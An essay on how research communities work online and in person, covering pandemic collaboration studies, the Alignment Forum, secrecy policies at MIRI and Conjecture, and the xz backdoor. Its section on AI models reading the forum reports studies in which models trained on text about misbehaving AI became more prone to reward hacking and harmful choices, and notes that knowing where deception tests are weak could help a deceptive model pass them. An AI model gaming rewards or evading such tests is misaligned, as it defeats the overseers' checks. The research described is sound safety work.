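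The growth in distant co-authorship is consistent with the loss of weak ties at MIT, because an email tie can begin with a single question, while a co-authored paper takes months of work, usually by people who already know that they want to work together. (Mazzarello and two of her co-authors worked on both studies.) Video calls make it easier to write a paper with someone on another continent, but they don't help a chemist meet the economist in the next building.

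Venturini and colleagues also treated everyone at the same institution as being in the same place, so they could not have detected a lost tie between two of its laboratories 100 metres apart. Some of the distant partnerships they counted probably weren't new. A postdoctoral researcher who moves from Boston to Zurich and keeps writing papers with her old group adds about 6,000 kilometres to the distance between them without forming a new partnership. Since the increase continued through 2023, when scientists were travelling to conferences again, some partnerships may have begun in person. A researcher could easily have met fewer new people during the lockdowns and written more papers with distant colleagues afterwards.

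### Programmers who already worked apart

Fackler and colleagues used a better comparison group, programmers on GitHub who had already been working apart for years. These programmers lived through the same pandemic but did not lose a shared workplace.

The researchers used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much one group changed after an event with how much a less affected group changed over the same period. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, any difference between their changes is the effect of the event. Suppose teams that shared an office went from 20 contributions a month to 12, while teams that didn't went from 20 to 18. Illness and stress, which affected everyone, would explain 2 of the 8 lost contributions, and losing the office would explain the other 6.

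Fackler and colleagues chose projects that had exactly three members in their first year. The members lived in the same place (a co-located team), in three different places (a distributed team), or two together and one elsewhere (a mixed team). Because projects tend to slow down as they age, the researchers first compared projects that began in 2018 with earlier projects at the same age. In the first year of the pandemic, co-located teams made about 65% as many contributions as they would otherwise have made, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Distributed and mixed teams showed no significant change.

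The researchers then compared the different kinds of team over the same months. Teams with at least one remote member made about 45% more contributions during the pandemic than comparable co-located teams. Most of this gap probably came from co-located teams doing worse, since teams with remote members had barely changed. The gap did not appear when the researchers repeated the comparison as if the pandemic had begun one or two years earlier, which makes it less likely that the gap arose simply because distributed projects last longer.

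The co-located teams already used GitHub, so they had the software to work apart, but they may have lacked the habit of writing things down. Distributed teams' notes explaining their changes were 17% longer, and longer notes were associated with more contributions, especially during the pandemic. Distributed teams also had more experienced members. Still, most of the gap remained after Fackler and colleagues accounted for these differences. Part of the gap arose because co-located teams were more likely to stop work altogether.

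In teams that had both co-located and remote members, the remote members seemed to benefit when their colleagues also had to work from home. Among the most consistently active projects, remote members' contributions rose by about 73% relative to those of colleagues who had shared a location. Fackler and colleagues suggest that remote members were better included once their teammates could no longer talk in person. But only about 12% of projects were active enough for this analysis, and the effect wasn't significant across all projects or with a looser definition of "active". If the effect is real, a researcher in Nairobi might do better in a team that works entirely online than as the only remote member of a group in Berkeley.

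### Emergency remote work and communities built online

The lockdowns are fairly good evidence that people can keep existing projects going without offices for a year or so, especially if they are used to working apart. The harm was greater for new acquaintances and new projects. This would make sense if people who know each other can rely for a while on the trust and shared knowledge they have already built. None of these studies followed a group long enough to see whether that trust and knowledge would run out.

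The lockdowns are much weaker evidence of how well a community designed to be online performs. MIT's researchers had only a few weeks to prepare for the closure, and nobody had designed their email system to replace corridor conversations. The bbchallenge project, by contrast, was online from the start. Institutions can also arrange informal contact online. Fackler and colleagues cite a field experiment in which virtual "water cooler" conversations helped remote newcomers, especially when the participants were similar in age, gender and ethnicity.

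The distributed teams on GitHub are the closest of these cases to an online community, but they had formed before the pandemic, so their success doesn't show how easily strangers can find one another online. EleutherAI's volunteers, however, found one another online in 2020, when MIT's researchers were making fewer new contacts by email.

EleutherAI may have benefited from the lockdowns. The restrictions hurt teams that were used to sharing an office, but they also left people with free evenings to volunteer for online projects. Once the restrictions ended, those volunteers had more ways to spend their time.

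## LessWrong and the Alignment Forum: conceptual alignment work online

Conceptual alignment research needs little equipment, so it should suit an online community better than training a large language model does. Much of the public discussion takes place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, science and AI that anyone can join, and the AI Alignment Forum, a smaller site for established researchers. The two sites share a team and a database.

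### How the Alignment Forum works

In March 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, opened an online forum for its own kind of mathematical work on AI. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) described the forum's main subject as how to make machines pursue the goals their developers intended. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* reported that after a few years the site had become hard to maintain and newcomers struggled to get started. The site also covered only one approach to alignment.

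The LessWrong team replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum with the AI Alignment Forum in October 2018. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) wrote that the team wanted to help create "a new hub" for technical alignment research. The site's 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, explains that journals or conferences might once have served this purpose best, but that a forum can publish immediately and let readers rate posts. It invites members to post any thought they would mention to a colleague in their lab. The founders were therefore trying to move informal conversations between colleagues online, as well as finished papers.

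Only about 50 to 100 members can post on the Alignment Forum without review. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough to qualify, and according to the FAQ, people are likely to be offered membership only after several existing members are excited about their work. Everyone else can take part through LessWrong, where all of the Alignment Forum's content also appears. If a student in Nairobi posts an argument on LessWrong, a member who likes it can promote it to the Alignment Forum, and she can then answer researchers who reply to it there. Since August 2021 she has also been able to submit a post directly and wait a few days for a decision. She can earn a reputation this way without having met anyone, although it depends on the members' judgment of her work.

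Authors earn karma, a reputation score, from readers' votes on their posts and comments. A vote from someone with a lot of karma counts for more than a newcomer's. The two sites keep separate scores, so karma earned on LessWrong for writing about topics other than alignment doesn't give a person's votes more weight on the Alignment Forum.

LessWrong also holds an annual review, in which users nominate, criticise and vote on posts from the previous year. The review of posts from 2020, for example, was still going on in January 2022, by which time people could see which ideas others had used.

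### Who writes the posts

Within three years of the Alignment Forum's launch, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or roughly two posts and eight comments a day. LessWrong is much larger. Its users published 748 posts across all subjects in November 2025, according to Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs both sites.

A few people write a large share of alignment theory. For *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected alignment articles from the Alignment Forum and arXiv, a preprint website. Most authors had written fewer than five articles, while six had written more than 60. The researchers used software to sort the articles into five groups by the similarity of their titles and abstracts.

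One group, "alignment foundations", had 988 articles. Its five most prolific authors were Stuart Armstrong (154), Scott Garrabrant (95), Abram Demski (94), John Wentworth (57) and a user called "Diffractor" (44). Their counts add up to 444, or 45% of the group, but the true share is lower because some of them co-wrote articles. In the group about systems such as language models, the top five accounted for at most 13%. The groups add up to 3,201 articles, 356 more than the two sources supplied, so all these shares are approximate. The forum's theorists thus had a small core and a large periphery, much like Polymath or bbchallenge.

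### Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed in posts

On the forum, Vanessa Kosoy, who lives in Israel, and Alexander Appel developed much of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent should make decisions when it can't describe the world exactly. A standard Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses, each of which gives every event a probability, and it shifts its confidence between them as evidence arrives. The usual proofs that such an agent will learn to act well assume that one of its hypotheses is true. But a real agent is much smaller than the world it lives in, so its hypotheses will probably all be wrong in some way.

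Kosoy and Appel's solution is to let a hypothesis allow a range of probabilities for an event. The agent then chooses the action with the best worst-case result. Suppose a bet pays $10 if it rains and costs $8 if it doesn't. An agent that puts the chance of rain at 50% accepts, because it expects to gain $1 on average. An agent that knows only that the chance is between 30% and 70% declines, because in the worst case, 30%, it would lose $2.60 on average. Much of the theory's mathematics concerns how such an agent can learn from new evidence without contradicting its own earlier plans.

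Kosoy had already written about incomplete models on MIRI's old forum. She and Appel began posting the full theory in August 2020, with many of the proofs in separate posts. The theory was hard to follow, and in January 2021 Adam Shimi, a researcher in France, posted a guide to it. That November, Kosoy extended the theory to agents that treat themselves as part of the physical world. She pointed out that such an agent could never consider it bad for an additional computation to run, even if the computation amounted to someone suffering. In 2023 David Matolcsi, a mathematician, argued in a post that this was a serious problem.

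Anyone can still read this exchange, including the objections, which is a fuller record than most theorists who share an office leave. But few people understood the theory well enough to criticise it, and the posts don't show how much their authors discussed in private. Kosoy also had professional ties to the field. The Alignment Journal, a new publication that she helps to edit, describes her as a former research associate at MIRI.

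### The logit lens

In August 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist posted *interpreting GPT* on LessWrong. The post describes a simple way to see how a language model's prediction of the next word develops.

The largest version of GPT-2, an open-weight model, turns each token into a list of 1,600 numbers and changes those numbers in 48 successive layers. After the last layer, it converts them into a score, called a logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the model's top prediction for what comes next. Nostalgebraist applied this final conversion to the numbers from earlier layers too, and called the method the logit lens.

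The earliest layers often gave nonsense, while later ones gave plausible guesses that gradually improved. For example, after the words "model with 175", where the correct next word was "billion", some layers predicted "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma. Nostalgebraist warned that the method shows only some of what happens inside the model.

The post came with a notebook of code that anyone could run in a web browser, so readers didn't need to trust a pseudonymous author. Readers also improved the work. Nostalgebraist had been puzzled that the numbers seemed to stop resembling the input after a single layer. Two readers, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested comparing each layer with the input instead of the output. The change was much smaller by that measure, and nostalgebraist added a long section about it to the post. Another reader proposed training a simple model on each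 layer's numbers to recover the input.

In May 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on more models. It worked badly on EleutherAI's GPT-Neo, though a variant of the method helped with some models. A possible reason, hinted at in the original post, is that a model could rearrange its numbers between layers without losing information, and the final conversion would then decode them incorrectly. For example, if the conversion maps a large first number to "cat" and a large second number to "dog", but layer 10 stores "cat" in the second position, the lens will show "dog" even though the model has made no mistake.

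EleutherAI's tuned lens corrects for this. It adds a small translator to each layer, which in this example would learn to swap the two numbers. Training adjusts only these translators, to bring their output as close as possible to the model's final prediction. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for GPT-Neo and BLOOM. The tuned lens was more reliable on models with up to 20 billion parameters.

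The paper came out two and a half years after the blog post, and people could do all of the work remotely. More than 70 later posts and comments link to the original post, the latest from July 2026. The Bau Lab at Northeastern University, which studies how AI models work, describes the post in teaching material as the first attempt to interpret a GPT-like model. *Week 1*, the opening page of a Northeastern course, lists it as required reading.

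The logit lens is a very favourable case, however, because it is an experiment rather than a conceptual argument, and a stranger with a free copy of GPT-2 could repeat it in minutes. Infra-Bayesianism has no such quick test. Readers can check its proofs, but that doesn't show whether the theory describes the agents that people should worry about.

### Forum posts and academic papers

Kirchner and colleagues started with 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers. Theoretical work, including governance work, was mostly on the forum, while applied work was mostly on arXiv. Forum posts usually had one author or a small team, but some arXiv papers had more than 60 authors.

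The count of three forum posts for every paper is misleading. The researchers noticed that the number of arXiv papers in their collection fell sharply after 2019, and suspected that the collection was out of date. They trained a program to recognise alignment papers and used it to find another 4,621. With these included, arXiv papers outnumbered forum posts by more than two to one, and the two sources had grown at similar speeds. But the program wasn't very accurate. Given one alignment paper and one other paper that alignment researchers had cited, it ranked them correctly about 75% of the time, so many of the added papers may not have been about alignment.

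*Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of respondents called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research.

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison since the field shifted towards experiments. The largest recent collection has the opposite bias, with nearly 4,000 papers but few forum posts, because it finds work through academic citations. A former quantitative trader built it for *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, posted in March 2026. The trader started with about 350 papers, found some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had an AI model select and summarise the relevant ones. A reader soon asked for the missing posts, and the trader began working on a way to add them.

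Forum authors can miss academic work too. Nostalgebraist wrote that they had not seen the logit lens observation made elsewhere, but a reader later found a paper from a few months before the post that used essentially the same technique on another model, BERT. Academics who cite the forum don't always credit the individual author. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists one post's author as "Alignment Forum".

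### Votes instead of referees

Members' posts go online without formal peer review, though the FAQ describes readers' ratings as a form of peer review. The comments on the logit lens post support this, since readers suggested tests, asked how the code worked and found the earlier paper. But this kind of review depends on qualified people choosing to read a post. *An Alignment Journal*, a March 2026 announcement, argues that forums sacrifice certified quality for speed, and that trends and hype can draw attention away from work that needs it.

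Votes are also a poor substitute for checking, because readers can upvote a post that is interesting, well written or agreeable without following its argument. Weighting votes by karma may help if experienced users judge better, but it also gives people whose views are already popular more say over what becomes popular next. Lightcone's fundraising post quotes a user who complained that authors were increasingly writing for the "lowest-common-LessWrong-denominator". LessWrong tries to limit the problem by letting readers vote separately on whether they agree with a comment and whether it is worth reading. The annual review helps too, though reviewers may judge a post by how influential it was. We don't know how well karma predicts whether a claim turns out to be correct.

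Conventional papers aren't necessarily more reliable than forum posts. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot for a larger review of alignment papers. The papers did best at stating their own limitations, but the pilot found no independent verification in any of them. The logit lens did better on independent verification than most published work.

Newcomers complain that the forum is hard to understand. Regulars use terms such as "embedded agency" and "mesa-optimizer" that mean little to most machine learning researchers, though new ideas often need new words. One reader who found the FAQ in late 2021 began with the first series it recommended and found it a confusing introduction. Another pointed out that the reading list had nothing on interpretability. The forum's founders did commission introductory material. Lightcone says that in 2017 learning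 the field from public sources was nearly impossible or took more than 200 hours, but that by 2020 many people could do it in 20 to 30 hours. Rohin Shah of DeepMind was more measured that year, saying the forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

AI has made quality control harder. Submissions to LessWrong more than tripled in 2025, and many broke its rules on AI-generated text. Lightcone's staff redesigned their moderation tools, which cut the time they spent on each batch by about 40%. They still have to look through the remaining submissions for promising newcomers, whom a stricter filter would shut out.

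### A journal for alignment

The Alignment Journal, managed by editors Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, is the most direct attempt to add formal review. It began inviting selected papers in September 2026, with plans to open submissions to everyone in October. Its initial plans are to pay reviewers and credit them by name. Reviewers also write a short guide to each accepted paper, explaining who should read it and what its weaknesses are. When a reader asked about judging experiments by their design before the results are known, which would reduce publication bias, an organiser replied in *An alignment journal coming soon* that this was probably a low priority.

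The journal's editors want claims that would still matter without any particular model or dataset, such as theorems, impossibility results and precise conceptual arguments. Infra-Bayesianism would fit well, but the logit lens probably wouldn't. The editors plan to reject interpretability papers that report findings from a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. Authors must normally post their work on a standard preprint site first, so a forum post alone isn't enough.

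The journal's eight senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, which should strengthen the field's links with academia. But a respected journal could make a contested judgement look more settled than it is. The founders list a "status-chasing bottleneck" among the ways the project could fail.

### How much of the work happens in Berkeley

An online forum with authors all over the world can still depend on institutions in a few places. The FAQ names seven institutions that support the forum's community. Five (MIRI, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, the Alignment Research Center and a centre at the University of California, Berkeley) were in the Bay Area, and the other two were in Oxford and London.

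Nobody appears to have counted where the authors live. Among the most prolific in the "foundations" group, Armstrong worked in Oxford, while Garrabrant and Demski worked for MIRI. Steven Byrnes, who ranked second in the group on human values, lives near Boston. Leading authors can clearly work outside Berkeley, but people there have had a large share of the influence.

It is even harder to tell where the ideas in a post came from. Kirchner and colleagues note that alignment researchers also share ideas in talks, private messages and semi-public drafts. A post may therefore contain only the conclusion of an argument that went on for months in one office. Some authors also hold back posts they consider hazardous.

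Lightcone wanted the Alignment Forum to make the field less dependent on personal conversations with a few researchers, and it says that it largely succeeded. But it has also invested heavily in places to talk in person. From August 2021 to March 2023 it ran the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace in Berkeley that an estimated 500 to 600 people used. It now runs Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet in the same city. Lighthaven cost $3.6 million to run in 2025, but customers paid for most of that, and LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects used more of its donations than Lighthaven did.

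Lightcone closed the offices mainly because its leaders had lost confidence in the wider movement that the offices served, but Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace also gave reasons related to the offices' value as a hub. Pace thought that few new projects had come from collaborations there, except between people who already had a long history together. Habryka reported that many alignment researchers found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley's social environment, and that some said they had better ideas after getting away. These are the impressions of people who were unhappy with the project, and Habryka said he didn't know whether the ideas were really better. They suggest, though, that putting researchers in one building doesn't guarantee the benefits of a hub, and that distance may help people disagree with their peers.

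Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley, now directly affects what appears online. In November 2025, 41 writers paid to stay there for Inkhaven, a programme that required each of them to publish a blog post every day. They wrote about 212 of that month's 748 LessWrong posts (28%) and 11 of the 20 with the most karma. Their posts were about three times as likely as others to reach the top 20. (Lightcone's figure is about twice, because it compares them with the average for all posts.) Most months have no such programme, many of the posts weren't about alignment, and people who pay for a month of writing are probably better writers than average. Still, people reading LessWrong from home that month could easily have missed how much of it was written at Lighthaven.

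Both websites also depend on this one organisation. Habryka warned in late 2025 that Lightcone would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. By June 2026 it had raised $1,457,155, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*. Habryka promised to find a good home for LessWrong's content if the money ran out, but did not expect to keep running the site for long on a much smaller budget.

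## Secrecy, trust and hazardous information

Alignment researchers sometimes withhold a result because they fear what others would do with it. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named this kind of danger an "information hazard" and defined it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it.

Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by how the information travels. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a weapon's blueprint. With an idea hazard, the general idea is enough, because a skilled person can work out the details. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something already public, which saves a malicious reader the trouble of searching for it. Clumsy attempts at suppression can also draw attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather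 dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Alignment researchers mostly worry that their results will speed up the development of dangerous AI or be misused. Someone who works out why a model reasons badly may also have found a way to make it reason better, and a large company could easily supply the missing details. A post about a weakness in a model's safeguards can help the developer fix it, but it can also help others exploit it.

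Bostrom aimed only to catalogue the hazards. He didn't estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of sharing, so a research group can't decide what to publish from his typology alone.

### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it specifically decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction to worries about open research that its reporters had seen.

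Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, explained the decision in MIRI's *2018 Update*. He argued that nobody can tell in advance which theoretical insights will prove dangerous, and compared two pieces of mathematics to show why. Interval arithmetic replaces a single rounded number with a lower and an upper bound, so the square root of 2 becomes "between 1.41 and 1.42". This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI could safely publish an alignment theory of that sort. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to inventing the programs that can. If MIRI's theory was more like probability theory, publishing it might help people build dangerous AI years later.

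Soares also thought that secrecy would help people think. MIRI had tried closed rooms and retreats where everyone understood that the ideas would stay private, and researchers reported that their brainstorming ranged more widely. In public work they had been avoiding ideas they hadn't yet checked for danger. These were the impressions of people who already took the danger seriously, and the retreats may also have helped by getting them away from email and meetings.

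Soares expected the secrecy policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit people and raise money, and to reduce feedback from visitors, remote scholars and researchers elsewhere. He planned to work hard on recruitment but expected MIRI to bear most of the other drawbacks in full. Online communities offer this kind of feedback, but only on research their members can see.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that the non-public research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He wasn't sure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He didn't mention secrecy as a possible cause, and MIRI kept most of its other research private too. One of the two public projects it found most interesting that year was Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism.

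*MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* repeated the verdict and put policy and public communication ahead of research. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, MIRI employee Duncan Sabien gave the personal opinion that the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing".

None of this shows that secrecy caused the failure, since ambitious research usually fails and nobody ran an open version of the same project. But secrecy made the failure less useful to others. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complained that for some research areas, nobody really knew what MIRI had tried or how it had gone. A researcher elsewhere could spend a year on an approach MIRI had already abandoned.

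Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023. In the online dialogue *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), he describes some problems that secrecy caused in a small team that Soares mentored there. Team members needed Soares's approval before repeating his ideas to outsiders. Because they were there to absorb his way of thinking, they had trouble telling which of their own ideas they could share, and this discouraged them from sharing anything. Soares also kept most of his detailed ideas from the team.

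When Kwa eventually discussed the work with another alignment researcher, Buck Shlegeris, he learned of enough problems that he would have left the project sooner had he known about them. Kwa blamed secrecy, but also the team's inexperience and its difficulty communicating with Soares. He thought the team could have worked openly until it began to get impressive results, and then gone private. That would be sensible if dangerous insights arrive gradually, but Soares argued that an insight that looks harmless might turn out to matter five or ten years later, when it would be too late to withdraw it.

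### From EleutherAI's open server to Conjecture

EleutherAI, by contrast, held nearly all its discussions in public. Its members also argued for releasing large models on safety grounds. Phang and colleagues explain that they didn't want the dangers of such models to stay hidden from the public. Someone who wants to examine a model's internal calculations needs the model itself, because a company website that returns only text doesn't show them.

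EleutherAI never intended to publish everything. Connor Leahy, one of its founders, later said that it wouldn't have released a model that was more capable than the best existing ones or larger than any before it. Its models were much smaller than GPT-3, so they gave researchers access to something companies could already build.

Members could discuss a planned release for weeks, but they couldn't vet a conversation before it happened. Phang and colleagues admit that they couldn't scrutinize all discussion as closely as major releases and relied on community norms instead. If a visitor posts a way to make training much cheaper, people in a dozen countries may read it before a moderator wakes up, and deleting it might only convince them that it's important.

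EleutherAI has since worked on another way to make open models safer, by leaving dangerous knowledge out of them. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data. The resulting models resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore that knowledge. They could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt, so the method doesn't make the information safe to publish.

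Leahy and Sid Black started Conjecture in 2022 partly because of these difficulties. Leahy said that hazardous information had been tricky to handle in an open community, though he thought EleutherAI had done an astonishingly good job. In its history of the period, EleutherAI puts the trouble with unpaid volunteers first and mentions information hazards only in a joke about finally being able to stop employees from sharing them.

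Conjecture decided not to release its research or its models by default. Leahy reasoned that nobody can take information back once it has spread, while a group that waits can still publish later.

Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* set up three levels of disclosure. Staff could share secret information only with specific individuals, private information with a loosely defined group, and public information with anyone. Every secret or private project had a list of the people who knew about it. To add someone to a secret project, a member first asked the project's leader and then gave everyone else a chance to object. A coordinator, initially Leahy, knew about every project and had the final word. Staff were to share secret and private information verbally where possible. Anyone who leaked it on purpose, including the company's leaders, would lose their job.

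The company justified all this with arithmetic. If each of 30 employees independently has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95^30, or about 21%. At 99% each, it is 74%. For a group of three at 95% each, it is 86%. The real chances are unknown and probably not independent, since people who work together pick up each other's habits. But the effect of group size is large enough to rule out telling a secret to a busy Discord server. With 100 members who are each 99% reliable, the chance of a leak would be about 63%.

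Readers of the policy found some practical problems. All members of a secret project had to agree before it could become merely private, so the secrecy became harder to relax as more people joined. One reader also feared that a busy coordinator would delay projects by months, because researchers would put off consulting people who could have helped.

Other organisations have been less strict. According to a reply to *What organizations other than Conjecture have esp public*…, Anthropic weighs the safety benefits of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and formally reviews difficult cases.

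### Why secrets suit small groups who meet

Two people can discuss an idea at a whiteboard and then wipe the board, but an online discussion usually leaves a record on a company's server, and everyone who receives a message can copy it. Conjecture therefore preferred speech to writing. But much of what makes a distributed group like EleutherAI work depends on its written record.

Rules are also easier to enforce among people who know each other. An employer can dismiss someone who leaks and take back their laptop and keys, although the person will still remember what they learned. A pseudonymous volunteer can leave and return under another name. Conjecture's leaders expected concern for reputation to do much to enforce the rules, because alignment was a small field in which a known leaker would have trouble finding another job.

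People who spend their days together also learn what their colleagues consider sensitive, including things no written rule covers. The same closeness can make secrecy harder to bear. Conjecture's staff were generally young and mostly immigrants, and they socialized mainly with their colleagues. The company worried that employees who couldn't talk about their work would become isolated, and so more likely to leak.

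A group can take most precautions against leaks without an office. A company with remote staff can check who they are, have them sign contracts and let them open documents only on computers it controls. Those computers can record who opened which file, while conversations in an office usually leave no record. Distributed groups already keep some secrets this way. For example, security staff from competing Linux distributors discuss unfixed flaws on a private mailing list. But they usually have to keep a secret for no more than two weeks, whereas MIRI was prepared to keep some for years.

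Secrets also leak from physical workplaces. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union designs for the atomic bomb while working at Los Alamos, an isolated laboratory under military guard. A research hub may be an especially bad place to keep a secret, because people move there partly to hear what everyone else is working on. Kwa's team feared that its way of thinking would spread to other alignment researchers and from them to OpenAI. A researcher who lives in a small town and keeps their laptop secure might be a safer person to tell than one who often goes to parties in Berkeley.

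A secret group has fewer people to find its mistakes, wherever its members work. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in a 1989 essay that this does the most harm when powerful people are attached to the mistake. An outsider can challenge them in a journal if the science is open, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political fight that the person with more authority tends to win. *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a similar argument by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who thought secrecy had stopped the US government from judging its enemies accurately.

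Kantrowitz offered few examples, and some secret organisations have done excellent research for decades. Cryptographers at America's National Security Agency seem to have known about an important code-breaking method years before academics published it. But the agency employs a great many mathematicians who can check one another's work. Kwa's team had about half a dozen members, most of them new to research, and would have benefited from an outsider's opinion much earlier.

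### The stranger who helped maintain xz

The compression tool xz, which most versions of Linux include, depended for years on one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements, which he accepted.

In the spring of 2022, other people nobody seemed to know complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should let someone else help run it. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems, that xz was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Over the following year, Jia Tan gained the right to change the code directly and then began to publish new versions. In February 2024, after more than two years of mostly ordinary work, Jia Tan released a version containing a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker into computers around the world.

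Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who had no role in xz, found the backdoor about a month later while investigating why logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than it should. He announced it publicly on 29 March. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux and a few systems that adopt new software quickly. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person or several. The people who had pressured Collin may have been part of the same scheme.

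Collin judged a stranger by their work, as open-source projects and online research communities normally do. This usually works because most people who do two years of good work are honest, but it fails against someone who does that work to gain trust. Collin was also close to exhaustion and had no colleague to share the decision with. An overworked moderator of a research forum could easily be in the same position.

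Debian, the volunteer-built operating system, checks its developers' identities as well as their work. Before someone becomes a full developer, existing developers normally have to sign the cryptographic key that will identify that person's contributions. They usually do so after meeting the person and looking at an official identity document, often at a conference. This makes it much harder for one person to pose as several, and means that other developers would usually know who a saboteur was.

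The check wouldn't necessarily have stopped Jia Tan. Debian's developers package xz but don't choose who maintains it, and the backdoored version entered Debian's test systems from outside. An identity document also shows who someone is but not what they intend, and a government could give its agent a genuine one. Meeting in person makes deception harder and riskier, which would deter some attackers but perhaps not a patient intelligence service. In mathematics, proof assistants avoid the problem because nobody has to trust whoever wrote a machine-checked proof.

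The openness that let Jia Tan in also allowed Freund to examine the suspicious program himself and warn everyone at once. A customer of a closed product might have reported slow logins and waited for a reply. Freund's discovery still depended heavily on luck, since he hadn't been looking for a backdoor. A private research group would be less likely to discover a spy by luck, because someone who joined only to read its secrets wouldn't need to change any code and might leave nothing for an outsider to notice.

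### When AI models read the forum

Alignment researchers now also have to consider that AI models may be trained on what they publish. Developers train models on text from the web, which can include posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A post explaining how a company tests its models for deception, and where the tests are weak, might help a deceptive model pass them. Some researchers also worry about a self-fulfilling prophecy. Models learn partly from their training text how AI systems behave, so a model trained on thousands of descriptions of AIs betraying their makers might become more likely to do the same.

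Anthropic found an accidental example in 2025. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4, an early version of the model sometimes acted as though it were in a fictional scenario from the company's own research on deceptive behaviour. The model's training data had included published transcripts of those experiments.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented documents that discussed AI systems cheating to get a high score but didn't demonstrate it. Models trained on documents saying that Claude behaves this way became more likely to cheat, though further training of the kind companies normally use removed the most severe cheating.

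In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in test questions. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

These results make the worry credible, but they don't show how much harm real forum posts do. The researchers added many documents written for the experiment, while alignment posts are a tiny part of a commercial model's training data. Novels and films about murderous robots may matter more. A model's answers to test questions are also an imperfect guide to what it would do with real power.

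One proposed remedy is a canary string, a unique code that an author puts in a document so that developers can find the document and leave it out of their training data. It works only if developers look for the code, and it doesn't cover summaries or quotations that omit it. Some models have reproduced the best-known canary string, so their developers evidently missed some pages that contained it.

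Westover (2025), in *What training data should developers filter to reduce risk from misaligned AI?*, proposed a narrower filter aimed at information about safety measures and ways to defeat them. This would leave most alignment research in the data, which matters because researchers increasingly use AI models in their work, and a model ignorant of the field would be a poor assistant. However, a model that can search the web might still find the filtered posts when it is in use.

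Researchers could also discuss the most sensitive tests in private, but then a student in Nairobi would learn less about them, and fewer people would look for their flaws. Tice and colleagues found that adding text about well-behaved AI made a large difference. This suggests a remedy that would harm an open forum much less, since it doesn't require taking down posts.

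## How online communities send researchers to physical hubs

Many alignment researchers first discover the field online and later move to the Bay Area or London to work in it. A common route is to read LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, take an online course, join a remote project in one's spare time, win a place on an in-person fellowship, and then look for a job near the people one met there. People can skip steps, and someone with a doctorate in machine learning may only need to look for a job.

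### From a forum to an office

BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, calls its courses the main entry point into the field. Its *Technical AI Safety* course is free and takes 30 hours, over either six days or six weeks. Participants read and write for two or three hours per unit, then discuss the material on Zoom with about eight others and an expert. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people across all its courses since 2022. People have to apply, but BlueDot doesn't seem to publish an acceptance rate.

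Someone who wants to try research can start with a hackathon, a short event where teams produce a small project, often in a weekend. By November 2025, Apart Research had run 45 of them with more than 5,000 participants, who submitted 485 reports. Few participants go much further with Apart itself. Its follow-up programme, the Studio, had supported 45 hackathon participants since December 2024.

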